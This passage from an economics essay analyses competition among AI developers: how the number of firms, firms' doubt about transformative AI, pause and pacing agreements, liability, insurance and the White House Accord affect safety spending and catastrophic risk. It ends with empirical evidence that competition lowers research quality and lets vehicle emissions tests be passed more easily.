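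Whether a third competitor makes the race more reckless depends on how much the firms fear a catastrophe. Polborn's equilibrium condition implies that it does if a firm would gain more by winning than it would lose in a catastrophe, both compared with losing the contest safely. A third competitor can make the race less reckless only if the loss would be larger than the gain. Shareholders with an enmity of 1 are an extreme case, because a catastrophe is no worse for them than losing safely.

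Neither model limits what a firm can spend, but in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) have firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed, so transformative AI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. They also find that each firm expects to benefit from the technology's arrival until the number of firms passes a critical point, after which each expects to lose but races anyway. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

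A simple race model, similar to the paper's but not taken from it, illustrates how these results can arise together. A fixed pool of resources is split equally among the firms. If they put all of it into speed, one of them would succeed at a hazard rate of 40 percent a year. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster equals the share of the winner's resources that went into speed. Safe AI is worth $2 trillion to the winner, a disaster costs each firm $1 trillion, and the discount rate is 5 percent.

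| Firms | Share put into speed, and chance of disaster | Expected value to each firm when AI arrives ($bn) | Chance of disaster if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.3% | 434 | 27.1% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 0 | 33.3% |
| 8 | 35.8% | −197 | 36.2% |

When a firm speeds up, some of the victories it gains are ones it would have had later anyway. That share is half when two firms compete, but only an eighth when eight do. Speed is therefore more attractive with eight firms than with two, because nearly all the extra chance of winning is taken from rivals.

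The critical number of firms here is four. With eight firms, each expects to lose $197 billion when the technology arrives, or $146 billion after discounting for the wait. A firm that stopped developing while the other seven carried on would expect to lose $256 billion, because it would face nearly the same danger with no chance of the prize. Tan's "suicide region" has the same logic, except that Tan takes the danger as given, whereas here the firms create it by how they divide their resources.

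The last column matches another of the paper's findings, that more resources per firm always bring the technology sooner, but their effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. In the illustration, this difference comes from impatience. When there are two firms, they look forward to the technology and hurry partly because they don't want to wait. More resources shorten the wait, so they can take more care. When there are eight, they dread the technology and gain by postponing it, which restrains them a little. With more resources, it will arrive soon whatever any one of them does, so that restraint weakens.

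Doubling resources has small effects in this example, but their direction matters for policy because limits on computing power, for instance, could make an industry with few firms less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities. The paper also finds that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances. Both proposals depend on the critical number, which nobody has measured for the real industry.

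Better safety research can also lead laboratories to speed up, which offsets some of the safety gain. In one scenario in Gan's model of three laboratories, the chance of catastrophe starts at 75 percent. A 25 percent rise in the productivity of safety research would cut it to 63 percent if the laboratories kept their pace. But they would respond by raising the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 66 percent.

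### What doubt does to the split

The firms in these models know that transformative AI is attainable. Adding doubt to Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't change how much safety a team chooses. Suppose the technology is attainable with probability *p*. If it isn't attainable, a team's precautions don't affect its payoff, and if it is, the payoffs are the same as before. The expected gain from cutting safety is therefore *pεse*/*μ*, and the expected loss is *pε*/*n*. Since *p* multiplies both, it cancels out, and a team that thinks the probability is 1 percent chooses the same safety level as one that is certain the technology is attainable.

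The same holds for any firm whose returns all depend on transformative AI. A doubtful firm may have a smaller budget, but it will divide a given budget the same way a confident firm would.

The result changes if capability work also earns ordinary returns. Suppose a firm has a fixed budget for capability work and catastrophic-risk safety work. The last dollar of capability work earns *a* from customers, whether or not transformative AI arrives, and safety work earns nothing from them. Let *m* be how much more the last dollar would be worth in safety than in capability if transformative AI does arrive. The firm should move money into safety until

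*pm* = *a*, or *m* = *a*/*p*.

If *a* is zero, the firm stops shifting money into safety when *m* is zero, whatever its credence in transformative AI. If *a* is 40 cents and the credence is 50 percent, the firm stops while a dollar moved into safety would still be worth 80 cents more in a world with transformative AI. At a credence of 5 percent, it stops while that dollar would be worth $8 more. A doubtful firm therefore skips a lot of safety work that it would badly want if the technology arrived.

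To see how large the effect could be, take a firm with $100 billion that spends a share *z* of it on capability and the rest on safety. If transformative AI is attainable, the firm gets there first with probability *z*/2, and its AI is then safe with probability 1 − *z*. Safe success is worth $4 trillion. The firm's expected receipts in billions of dollars are

2,000*pz*(1 − *z*) + 100*az*,

which are highest when the share spent on safety is 1/2 − *a*/(40*p*), or zero if that is negative.

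| Credence | Safety share if customers repay nothing | Safety share if they repay 40 cents per dollar of capability work | Safety share if they repay 80 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 48% | 46% |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 5% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The starting point of 50 percent comes from the simple formula and is no guide to real budgets, but the pattern down each column carries over. The firm's safety share falls slowly as its credence drops from 50 to 10 percent, then collapses below that. Doubt also does not reduce the danger if the doubter turns out to be wrong. When customers repay 40 cents, a firm with a credence of 5 percent that wins the race has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster, compared with 52 percent for a firm with a credence of 50 percent.

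As with total spending in the contest model, credence and prize matter only through their product, the technology's expected value. Safety work is squeezed when that value is low compared with the income from today's customers, so doubt alone is not enough. This is more likely at a cloud company with many customers than at a laboratory that relies on investors' hopes for its funding.

How customers affect a laboratory is less clear. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and paying customers. Gan notes that, according to one leading laboratory's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. Some of that spending improves the next product and will earn ordinary returns later. The returns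 on the rest are more distant and speculative. A laboratory that came to doubt transformative AI should cut its speculative capability research as well as safety research, and give more computing power to customers.

The derivation holds rivals' plans and the firm's credence fixed, and it ignores any effect of the firm's own work on whether transformative AI arrives. Its most debatable assumption is that catastrophic-risk safety work earns nothing from customers. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, came partly out of safety research and became a standard way of making chatbots useful. The result depends on the difference between the ordinary returns on the two kinds of work. If safety work earned 30 cents per dollar and capability work 40, a firm with a credence of 5 percent would spend 45 percent of its budget on safety instead of 30 percent. If safety work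 earned more than capability work, doubt would increase safety's share of the budget.

A doubtful firm might also plan to put off safety work until the technology begins to look likely. That saves money if nothing comes of the technology, but a firm that waits until it is convinced may miss the stage when the research would help most. In Gan's model of a single laboratory, early safety research reduces the danger at every later stage of development. If the laboratory takes computing power from customers for this research and uses most of it at the start, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a milder scenario.

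### Safety work that customers pay for

Everyday safety work doesn't depend on *p*. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers this year, however far off transformative AI is. In the derivation, such work counts as spending that earns ordinary returns, so a firm that grows more doubtful about transformative AI has no reason to cut it and may expand it.

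Competition can increase this kind of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the travel agency example in an economic model where one company supplies an AI model to several competing firms that build products on it. Accidents such as toxic answers or unqualified advice cost these firms money. Both the firms and the supplier can pay for more safety training, which makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The supplier's training benefits every firm, while a firm's own training benefits only itself.

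A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Because the industry as a whole doesn't gain from those sales, firms invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. Tsoy's formulas imply that four firms whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) do 41 percent more safety training than that, if accident costs halve whenever training data doubles. This effect, called business stealing, also leads firms to overspend in a race, but here it benefits customers. The firms still do about 6 percent less safety training than would be best for themselves and their customers together, and that comparison leaves out the direct harm of accidents to customers.

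The supplier may invest too little in safety training, because it earns money from that training only by charging higher fees, which it must negotiate with each firm. Suppose the supplier has half the bargaining power and charges a subscription, and that its safety data must grow fourfold to be twice as useful to the firms. If the firms also do some training of their own, the supplier collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. Together the firms would be willing to pay for more data, but because each negotiates separately, none has a reason to offer.

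In Tsoy's model, adding firms lowers each firm's own target for safety training, because each sells less and has less to gain from cutting its accident costs. With enough firms, however, the supplier's investment rises because more customers benefit from it. Tsoy assumes that the supplier pays none of the cost of accidents directly, but an extension that makes the supplier liable gives similar results.

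Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains why market pressure does not extend to them. Customers have much less reason to avoid a product that mainly endangers other people than one that harms its users. Courts could make up for this by awarding damages, but a company that owes more than it owns can't pay the full amount (lawyers call such a company judgment-proof). A company worth $2 trillion that caused $50 trillion of damage would pay at most 4 percent of it, so it would ignore most of the harm even if courts were perfectly reliable.

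Safety research also has high upfront costs, and rivals can use many of its results without paying. A company can therefore truthfully report spending more on safety every year while spending almost nothing on reducing catastrophic risk. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, so that an insurer with its own money at stake would monitor developers. The problem exists whether or not insurance is the best remedy.

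### Who can afford to be careful

A firm that wants to do more on safety than its rivals must be able to afford it. In the lottery contest with four firms, each spent $187.5 billion and expected to be $62.5 billion better off than if it dropped out. That surplus is the most it could spend on a safety measure that brought it no benefit. In the all-pay auction, the firms' expected combined spending equalled the value of the prize, so none expected a surplus. A firm that alone adopted a costly measure of this kind would do better to drop out.

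The firm loses even more if the safety measure slows it down. Suppose one of the four firms in the lottery spends 25 cents on safety for every dollar it spends on capability, and its rivals do not. Each unit of capability costs it 25 percent more, so it buys less capability while its rivals buy more.

| | One firm's position if no firm adopts the rule | If it alone adopts the rule | If all four adopt the rule |
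|---|---|---|---|
| Capability spending ($bn) | 187.5 | 83 | 150 |
| Safety spending ($bn) | 0 | 21 | 37.5 |
| Chance of winning | 25% | 12% | 25% |
| Expected surplus ($bn) | 62.5 | 14 | 62.5 |

If only one firm follows the 25-cent rule, it gives up more than three quarters of its surplus to fund $21 billion of safety work. At 50 cents per dollar, it would have to leave the race. If all four firms follow the 25-cent rule, they fund $150 billion of safety work between them and none is worse off, because each has the same chance of winning as before and the money comes out of spending that only cancelled out the other firms' spending. In the all-pay auction, a firm that adopts the rule alone drops out, but four firms that all adopt it spend an average of $200 billion on safety without reducing their expected profit.

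Rent dissipation therefore leaves a single firm unable to afford safety, but a common rule could let all the firms fund it at little cost if the capability spending it replaced affected only who wins. If the rule also displaced data centres that customers would have paid for, the firms would lose part of their ordinary returns. Getting rivals to adopt such a rule and keep to it is a separate problem, which models of pacing and stopping address.

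A firm that gains no surplus from the race may still have money for safety. Alphabet could pay for a great deal of safety work from its search profits even if it expected to gain nothing from transformative AI. But its shareholders would then bear the whole cost, and they would do better if the company left the race. A specialised laboratory has no such profits and has to persuade investors to pay for precautions that reduce its chance of winning.

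A larger surplus would not be enough by itself either. In the derivation above, a firm with a credence of 2 percent, whose customers repay 40 cents of every dollar it spends on capability, spends nothing on catastrophic-risk safety work. It would still spend nothing if it had no rivals and plenty of cash, provided the payoffs from its own work stayed the same.

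## When competing firms slow down or stop

A safety rule that binds every firm may set each of them back only a little, but firms have to want the rule and expect their rivals to follow it. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh take the two remarks to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. Other firms might not, particularly if they doubt that AI will ever be powerful enough to be dangerous.

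### Building or pausing

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to get transformative AI first, but if either accelerates, both bear the cost of a more dangerous technology. If being first is worth $3 trillion, being second is worth $1 trillion, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent, then accelerating alone brings an expected gain of $500 billion.

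If the danger costs each country less than $500 billion, each accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than at the normal pace. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If the danger costs more, each country prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it. But once one accelerates, the other bears the cost anyway and does better to accelerate too. This is an assurance game, like the one between the firms that would both have stayed out of the race if each had been sure the other would. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and concludes that accumulating existential risk could make cooperation possible.

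The same reasoning applies to the two firms in the earlier example, each worth $2,000 billion now and $3,000 billion if it wins. Suppose a disaster would leave both firms worthless, and ordinary returns exactly cover the cost of building. A firm that builds while its rival pauses gains $1,000 billion if the AI is safe and loses $2,000 billion if disaster strikes. It should pause too if it thinks the chance of disaster is above one in three. The harm of losing to a rival doesn't affect this threshold, because a rival that has paused can't win.

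The threshold for joining a pause depends on how bad a disaster would be for whoever makes the decision. Someone who thinks disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good should join if the chance of disaster is above 1 percent. A firm that could gain $18 trillion, and counted only its own $2 trillion business as the loss, would keep building unless the chance was above 90 percent.

Doubt about the technology makes a pause harder if building is profitable in the meantime. Suppose building earns the first firm $20 billion more than it costs, even if transformative AI never arrives. If *p* is the firm's credence and *d* is the chance that transformative AI causes a disaster, the firm should join a pause only if

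*p*(1,000 − 3,000*d*) + 20 < 0.

| Credence in transformative AI | Chance of disaster above which the firm joins a pause |
|---|---|
| 50% | 35% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 5% | 47% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 1% | It never does |

If the firm sees only a 1 percent chance of transformative AI, it keeps building even if it is certain that such AI would end in disaster, because stopping would give up a sure $20 billion to avoid something it hardly expects. An assurance game between two confident firms, in which each would stop if the other did, can therefore become a race if one of them is replaced by a firm that doubts transformative AI but profits from building.

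Abraham and colleagues also consider a race between two countries that lasts many rounds, with a small chance in each that transformative AI arrives. If one country accelerates, the other can punish it by accelerating from then on. This threat can hold both to the normal pace if transformative AI is unlikely enough to arrive in any one round and the countries earn more in the meantime when both go slowly than when both hurry. Companies could be in that position if much of their spending only cancels out their rivals'. The threat works only if each side can see what the other is doing.

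### How far a race goes before it stops

Firms may also race for a while and then stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that develop their technology at the same steady pace until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Development risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends on how advanced the leading firm is, and it ends once both firms have stopped.

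A firm should continue development as long as each further year raises its future profits by a larger percentage than the annual hazard rate. Suppose another year's work would raise all its future profits by 8 percent. If the hazard rate is 5 percent a year, the firm gains 8 percent of its future profits for a 5 percent risk of losing them all, so it continues. If the hazard rate is 9 percent, it stops. The discount rate makes no difference, because it reduces the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

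Because the percentage gain depends on how advanced the rival is, there is a lower and an upper limit on how far the race can go. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and wrongly believed the rival was about to stop. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race never passes the upper limit. At that point, either firm can end the race by stopping first, because the other would then stop immediately.

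The upper limit can still be very dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm's share of a growing market depends on how advanced it is. With the values used for their charts, the chance of disaster is 44 percent by the lower limit and 78 percent by the upper. In the equilibrium they plot, both firms continue to the upper limit. The firms understand the danger and act rationally, but they accept it because profits are growing quickly and they have only profits to lose.

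A higher hazard makes firms stop sooner in this model, but the opposite can happen if the danger continues after they stop, for example because existing systems remain in use. Stopping then prevents only a further increase in the hazard. Suppose another year of development would permanently raise the hazard rate by half a percentage point, and the discount rate is 5 percent. If the hazard is already 1 percent a year, the increase costs a firm about 8 percent of its future profits. If it is already 10 percent, the increase costs only about 3 percent, because the firm doesn't expect to survive long anyway. If the extra year would also raise profits by 5 percent, the firm stops in the first case and continues in the second.

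### Slow news and distrust

A firm that stops can't end the race until its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh show that if finding out takes long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would fall behind while the danger continued. For example, suppose a year of development raises a firm's own profits by 15 percent and cuts its rival's by 10 percent, the hazard rate is 20 percent and the discount rate is 10 percent. By their formula, endless racing is an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than ten years on average to discover that its rival has stopped. It is hard to believe that a large AI company could stop training new models for that long without anyone noticing. Shorter delays should prolong a race but still allow it to end.

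Distrust is a bigger problem, which Fudenberg and Koh model by supposing that each firm may be a "crazy" type that never stops. Their main example has a hazard rate of 100 percent a year. If news of a stop takes an average of two years to arrive, their formulas give three zones.

| Chance each firm gives its rival of being rational | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Race until disaster |
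| 9% to 17% | Either stop together at once or race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Can still stop together, and may also find it worthwhile to stop first |

In the top zone, two rational firms may still race forever, but the probability falls quickly as each becomes more confident that the other is rational. If each sees a 50 percent chance that the other is rational, the probability that they race forever is at most about 4 percent. This limit does not apply if one of the firms really will never stop.

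These trust levels are low because the danger in the example is extreme. With the earlier 20 percent hazard rate and news that takes six months to arrive, rational firms race until disaster unless each thinks there is at least a 24 percent chance that the other is rational. A "crazy" firm may be rational in the ordinary sense but believe that AI poses no danger, so a firm can distrust a rival simply because they disagree about the risk.

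Better monitoring does not always help. Suppose in the main example that each firm thinks the other is about 8 percent likely to be rational. If it takes more than about two years and four months to learn whether the other has stopped, the firms can agree to stop on a given day, because waiting to check is too dangerous. If it takes between about seven months and two years and four months, waiting is safe enough that each firm prefers to let the other stop first, and the agreement fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only if it takes less than about seven months.

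### Keeping pace with safety research

In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily. In their model, each firm can choose any speed up to a maximum and can resume after a pause. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research.

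Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' maximum speed. A year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 20 percent and cuts its rival's by 10 percent. Each firm's profits therefore grow by about 10 percent a year if both race, and by about 5 percent if both keep to the pace of safety research. Racing together is worth an extra 5 percent a year to each firm. For simplicity, suppose also that the hazard rate is the same however far ahead of safety research the firms are.

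If that hazard rate is below 5 percent a year, both firms are better off racing. Between 5 and 10 percent, both would prefer to go slowly, but racing and pacing are both equilibria. A leader that slows down while its rival races gives up half of its own 20 percent growth, so it will slow down alone only if the hazard rate is above 10 percent. Above that level, pacing is still an equilibrium but permanent racing is not.

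If firms think disaster is unlikely, they keep racing even if they trust each other. When the hazard rate is below 5 percent, they have no coordination problem to solve, and monitoring would only confirm that both are doing what they want. An agreement is useful between 5 and 10 percent, where each firm would slow down if it expected the other to. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits as the cost of disaster. A firm that also cared about harm to others would be willing to slow down at a lower hazard rate.

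Doubt about the technology pushes firms towards racing here too. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will become capable enough to cause a disaster, and that the hazard rate would then be 20 percent a year. It will at first behave as if the hazard rate were 2 percent. But if today's customers pay for better models, the same doubt reduces the profits it expects from going faster by much less, or not at all. Each year without a disaster also makes the firm more confident that there was never any danger.

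Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If safety research moved at 80 percent of the firms' maximum speed, the first threshold would fall from 5 to 2 percent and the second from 10 to 4 percent.

Secrecy has the opposite effect. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that for intermediate hazard rates, pacing is sustainable only if the time between development and release is short enough. Secrecy does the most harm when the hazard rate is just high enough for firms to prefer pacing to racing. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 12 percent, firms can tolerate a lag of about six and a half years if the hazard rate is 7 percent, about 17 months if it is 5.5 percent, and only about three months if it is 5.1 percent.

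### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan estimates how much rivalry speeds up AI development. Gan models three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If a common rule holds all three to the same research pace, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent.

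A slower pace is safer in the model mainly because safety research has more time to reduce the danger of each later step. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that removes enough danger to make up for what it loses by waiting. If *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize, the delay has to reduce the cumulative hazard by at least

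*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

With three laboratories, a discount rate *r* of 0.25 percent, a *κ* of 0.075 and a *π* of 0.5, this comes to about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule it is only *r*, or 0.25 percent. The figures differ partly because a single laboratory controls only a third of the danger, so slowing down brings it less safety for the same delay. They also differ because a laboratory that gets ahead takes the prize from its rivals, which gains the industry as a whole nothing. Gan removes these motives one at a time.

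| Why laboratories hurry, apart from impatience | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize and neglected danger | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Prize only | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Neglected danger only | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the prize first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, about 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the other motive accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. Because each motive makes the other stronger, there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them.

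These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories use half of their computing power for capability research, and sets *κ* to produce that share. The large role of the prize follows partly from that choice, because impatience and neglected danger could not explain such a fast race by themselves.

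If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the prize accounts for 69 percent of the gap when removed first and 20 percent when removed second. Below about 12 percent, the calibration fails because impatience and neglected danger alone make laboratories race at least that fast. This agrees with Fudenberg and Koh's result that firms have little reason to slow down together when they see little danger.

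Gan's laboratories are sure that transformative AI is coming, and their income from customers doesn't affect their decisions. The common rule would take nearly all computing power away from capability research. A real company could sell the spare capacity, but it would also have to persuade customers to keep paying for models that hardly improved.

### What each remedy changes

Gan's model can compare several ways of slowing a race, because each changes a different part of the calculation.

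| Change | What it affects | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 75% |
| One laboratory alone adopts the common-rule pace | Its own speed | 57% |
| Every laboratory puts 25% of its computing power into safety, up from 5% | Danger at a given speed | 54% |
| Two laboratories instead of three | Number of rivals | 53% |
| The prize is 25% of the industry's value instead of 50% | What the winner gains | 49% |
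| A head start counts for half as much | How far speed helps a laboratory win | 49% |
| Common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | Everyone's speed | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on the delay | Everyone's speed | 6% |

One laboratory's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would, because its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. Extra safety work is also less effective without a limit on speed. When every laboratory puts 25 percent of its computing power into safety, research with the rest becomes less dangerous, so the laboratories raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe is then 54 percent, compared with 4.1 percent if a common rule also limited speed.

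An agreement could limit how capable AI may become, as well as how fast it develops. *Racing to Ruin* suggests that such a ceiling is hard to sustain at the levels where it would do the most good. At an upper limit of capability, neither firm would want to go on, but by then they would have already run most of the risk. If both stopped earlier, either would gain by going on alone, so the agreement would need penalties. Fudenberg and Koh note that if stopping is reversible, the threat of resuming development might hold firms to an earlier stop. Firms would also need a measure of capability that they all accepted and couldn't easily manipulate.

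Verification affects what firms know about one another, so it is most useful if they already want to slow down but fear that a rival secretly has a better model. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could work inside companies and reveal the companies' progress before they release a model. A company that sees little danger would have no reason to slow down just because an evaluator reported that its rivals had.

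Sharing the prize reduces the reward for speed without requiring anyone to measure it, but Tan calculated that rivals facing a severe risk would have to split the winnings almost equally. Publishing research can have a similar effect. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, Gan's laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each one's research would add to the danger for all of them. In practice, publication is slower and less complete, and it would also help foreign competitors.

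Mergers leave each remaining laboratory with fewer rivals to take the prize from and more control over the danger. But even a single firm would ignore harm to everyone except its owners.

Liability makes the firm pay for more of that harm. In the two-firm example, a firm would join a pause if the chance of disaster was above 33 percent. If it also had to pay $4 trillion for harm to others, the threshold would fall to 14 percent. It couldn't pay that much after a disaster destroyed its business, which is why Trout favours compulsory insurance. Trout recommends a specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, and would bar a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Insurance can make a firm more careless, because someone else pays for the damage. It reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring and pricing more than make up for that carelessness.

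Compulsory insurance has a further advantage if firms doubt the technology, because the price depends on the insurer's estimate of the danger, not the firm's. The firm with a credence of 1 percent, for example, earned $20 billion from building and would never join a pause. If an insurer put the overall chance of a disaster at 1 percent, it would have to charge at least $40 billion for $4,000 billion of cover. Building alone is worth at most $30 billion to the firm, so it would stop. But it might be very hard to find an insurer that could pay such a claim.

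Governments could also change what firms pay for computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how competitors that divide their spending between safety and performance respond to the price of computing power. Subsidising a competitor that is much more safety-conscious than the others often makes the race safer, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can often do harm. One possible reason, based on Armstrong and colleagues' model, is that a leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead, so a subsidy that helped a slightly more careful follower catch up would make the leader take fewer precautions.

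### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the agreement as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, to have an internal team check that its internal controls work, to hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

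The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company gains as much as before by getting ahead. Gan therefore concludes that the accord will not slow the race. The audits could still reduce the danger by making companies do more or better safety work, but in Gan's model they would then race faster, which would undo part of the benefit. The companies say it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law. That would make the audits compulsory but still leave each company free to choose its own speed.

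Gan's model does not cover what the audits might reveal. If auditors told companies how advanced their rivals' unreleased models were, this would shorten the lag that makes pacing hard to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, so at present it offers rivals little reassurance. It also leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, two of the four largest spenders on data centres.

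The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could use those meetings to negotiate a common pace. Competition law may make this difficult, because an agreement among rivals to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Gan suggests that regulators could distinguish agreements on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that exempting agreements on pace would be harmless. Some critics of pacing have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

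## What competition has done to safety in practice

Gan's estimates of how much rivalry adds to the danger from AI come from a model, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check them against. But economists have measured what competition did to the quality of scientific research, the honesty of vehicle tests, the risks that banks took and the safety of nuclear plants. The evidence from AI companies is more limited. It includes a promise of computing power that OpenAI reportedly did not keep, safety policies that depend on what rivals do, and a few recent cases in which a company held back at its own expense.

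### Rushed research on proteins

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores each structure on objective measures of quality, such as how much detail the experiment could resolve. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used these scores to test whether competition to publish first makes research worse. They estimated how promising each structure was by predicting its citations from facts researchers knew before they started, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it.

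Researchers were 4 percentage points more likely to race each other to finish structures at the 90th percentile of promise than those at the 10th, a 60 percent increase. They finished the more promising structures more than two months faster, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked separately at federally funded groups whose job was to cover a wide variety of proteins and who cared less about publishing first. In these groups, quality fell less for more promising proteins. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project appeared. Researchers who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks. Together, these results are good evidence that competition itself caused much of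 the decline.

Losing one of these races does limited damage. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams beaten to publication received 21 percent fewer citations. Suppose another month of work would make a paper 2 percent more valuable, and coming second would make it 21 percent less valuable. The team should publish now if the chance of a rival finishing within the month is above about 9 percent. If coming second left the team with nothing, as it does a firm in the two-firm model, that threshold would fall to about 2 percent. A race for transformative AI could therefore put much more pressure on quality than a race to publish a protein structure.

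Later teams studied the same proteins again and eventually recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has taken 19,000 to 55,000 extra experiments since 1971, at a total cost of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, or $120,000 per structure. An AI company can likewise correct a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it may have no second chance after a catastrophe, so the same amount of haste could do far more harm.

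### Vehicle testers who want to keep their customers

Many governments license private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. Drivers want to pass, and the fumes mostly harm other people, so a garage can attract customers by being lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State, where the government fixes the price of a test. The average pass rate was 93 percent. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised it by about 0.09 percentage points, after controls for the car's age, mileage and model. At that rate, when a garage gains one more nearby rival, about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise fail will pass.

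The effect is small, but two comparisons suggest that competition caused it. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of city governments and utilities, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. An extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.25 percentage points for cars built before 2001, but had almost no effect for newer cars, for which mechanics had more trouble faking a pass. The older cars could take the test with two electronic self-checks incomplete, while newer cars were allowed only one.

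New garages, most of which closed within two years, responded to each nearby rival about four times as strongly as established garages did. A new AI laboratory could respond similarly if it has to win customers quickly and has little reputation to lose.

The effect was much larger in Chile, where some towns had only one testing firm until the government brought in another. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to compare the same firms and vehicles before and after a competitor arrived. At existing firms, the chance of passing the whole inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose from 90 to about 95 percent, so the firms rejected only half as many polluting cars. Pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the new competitor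 opened, presumably because firms wanted to be known for easy tests by the time it did.

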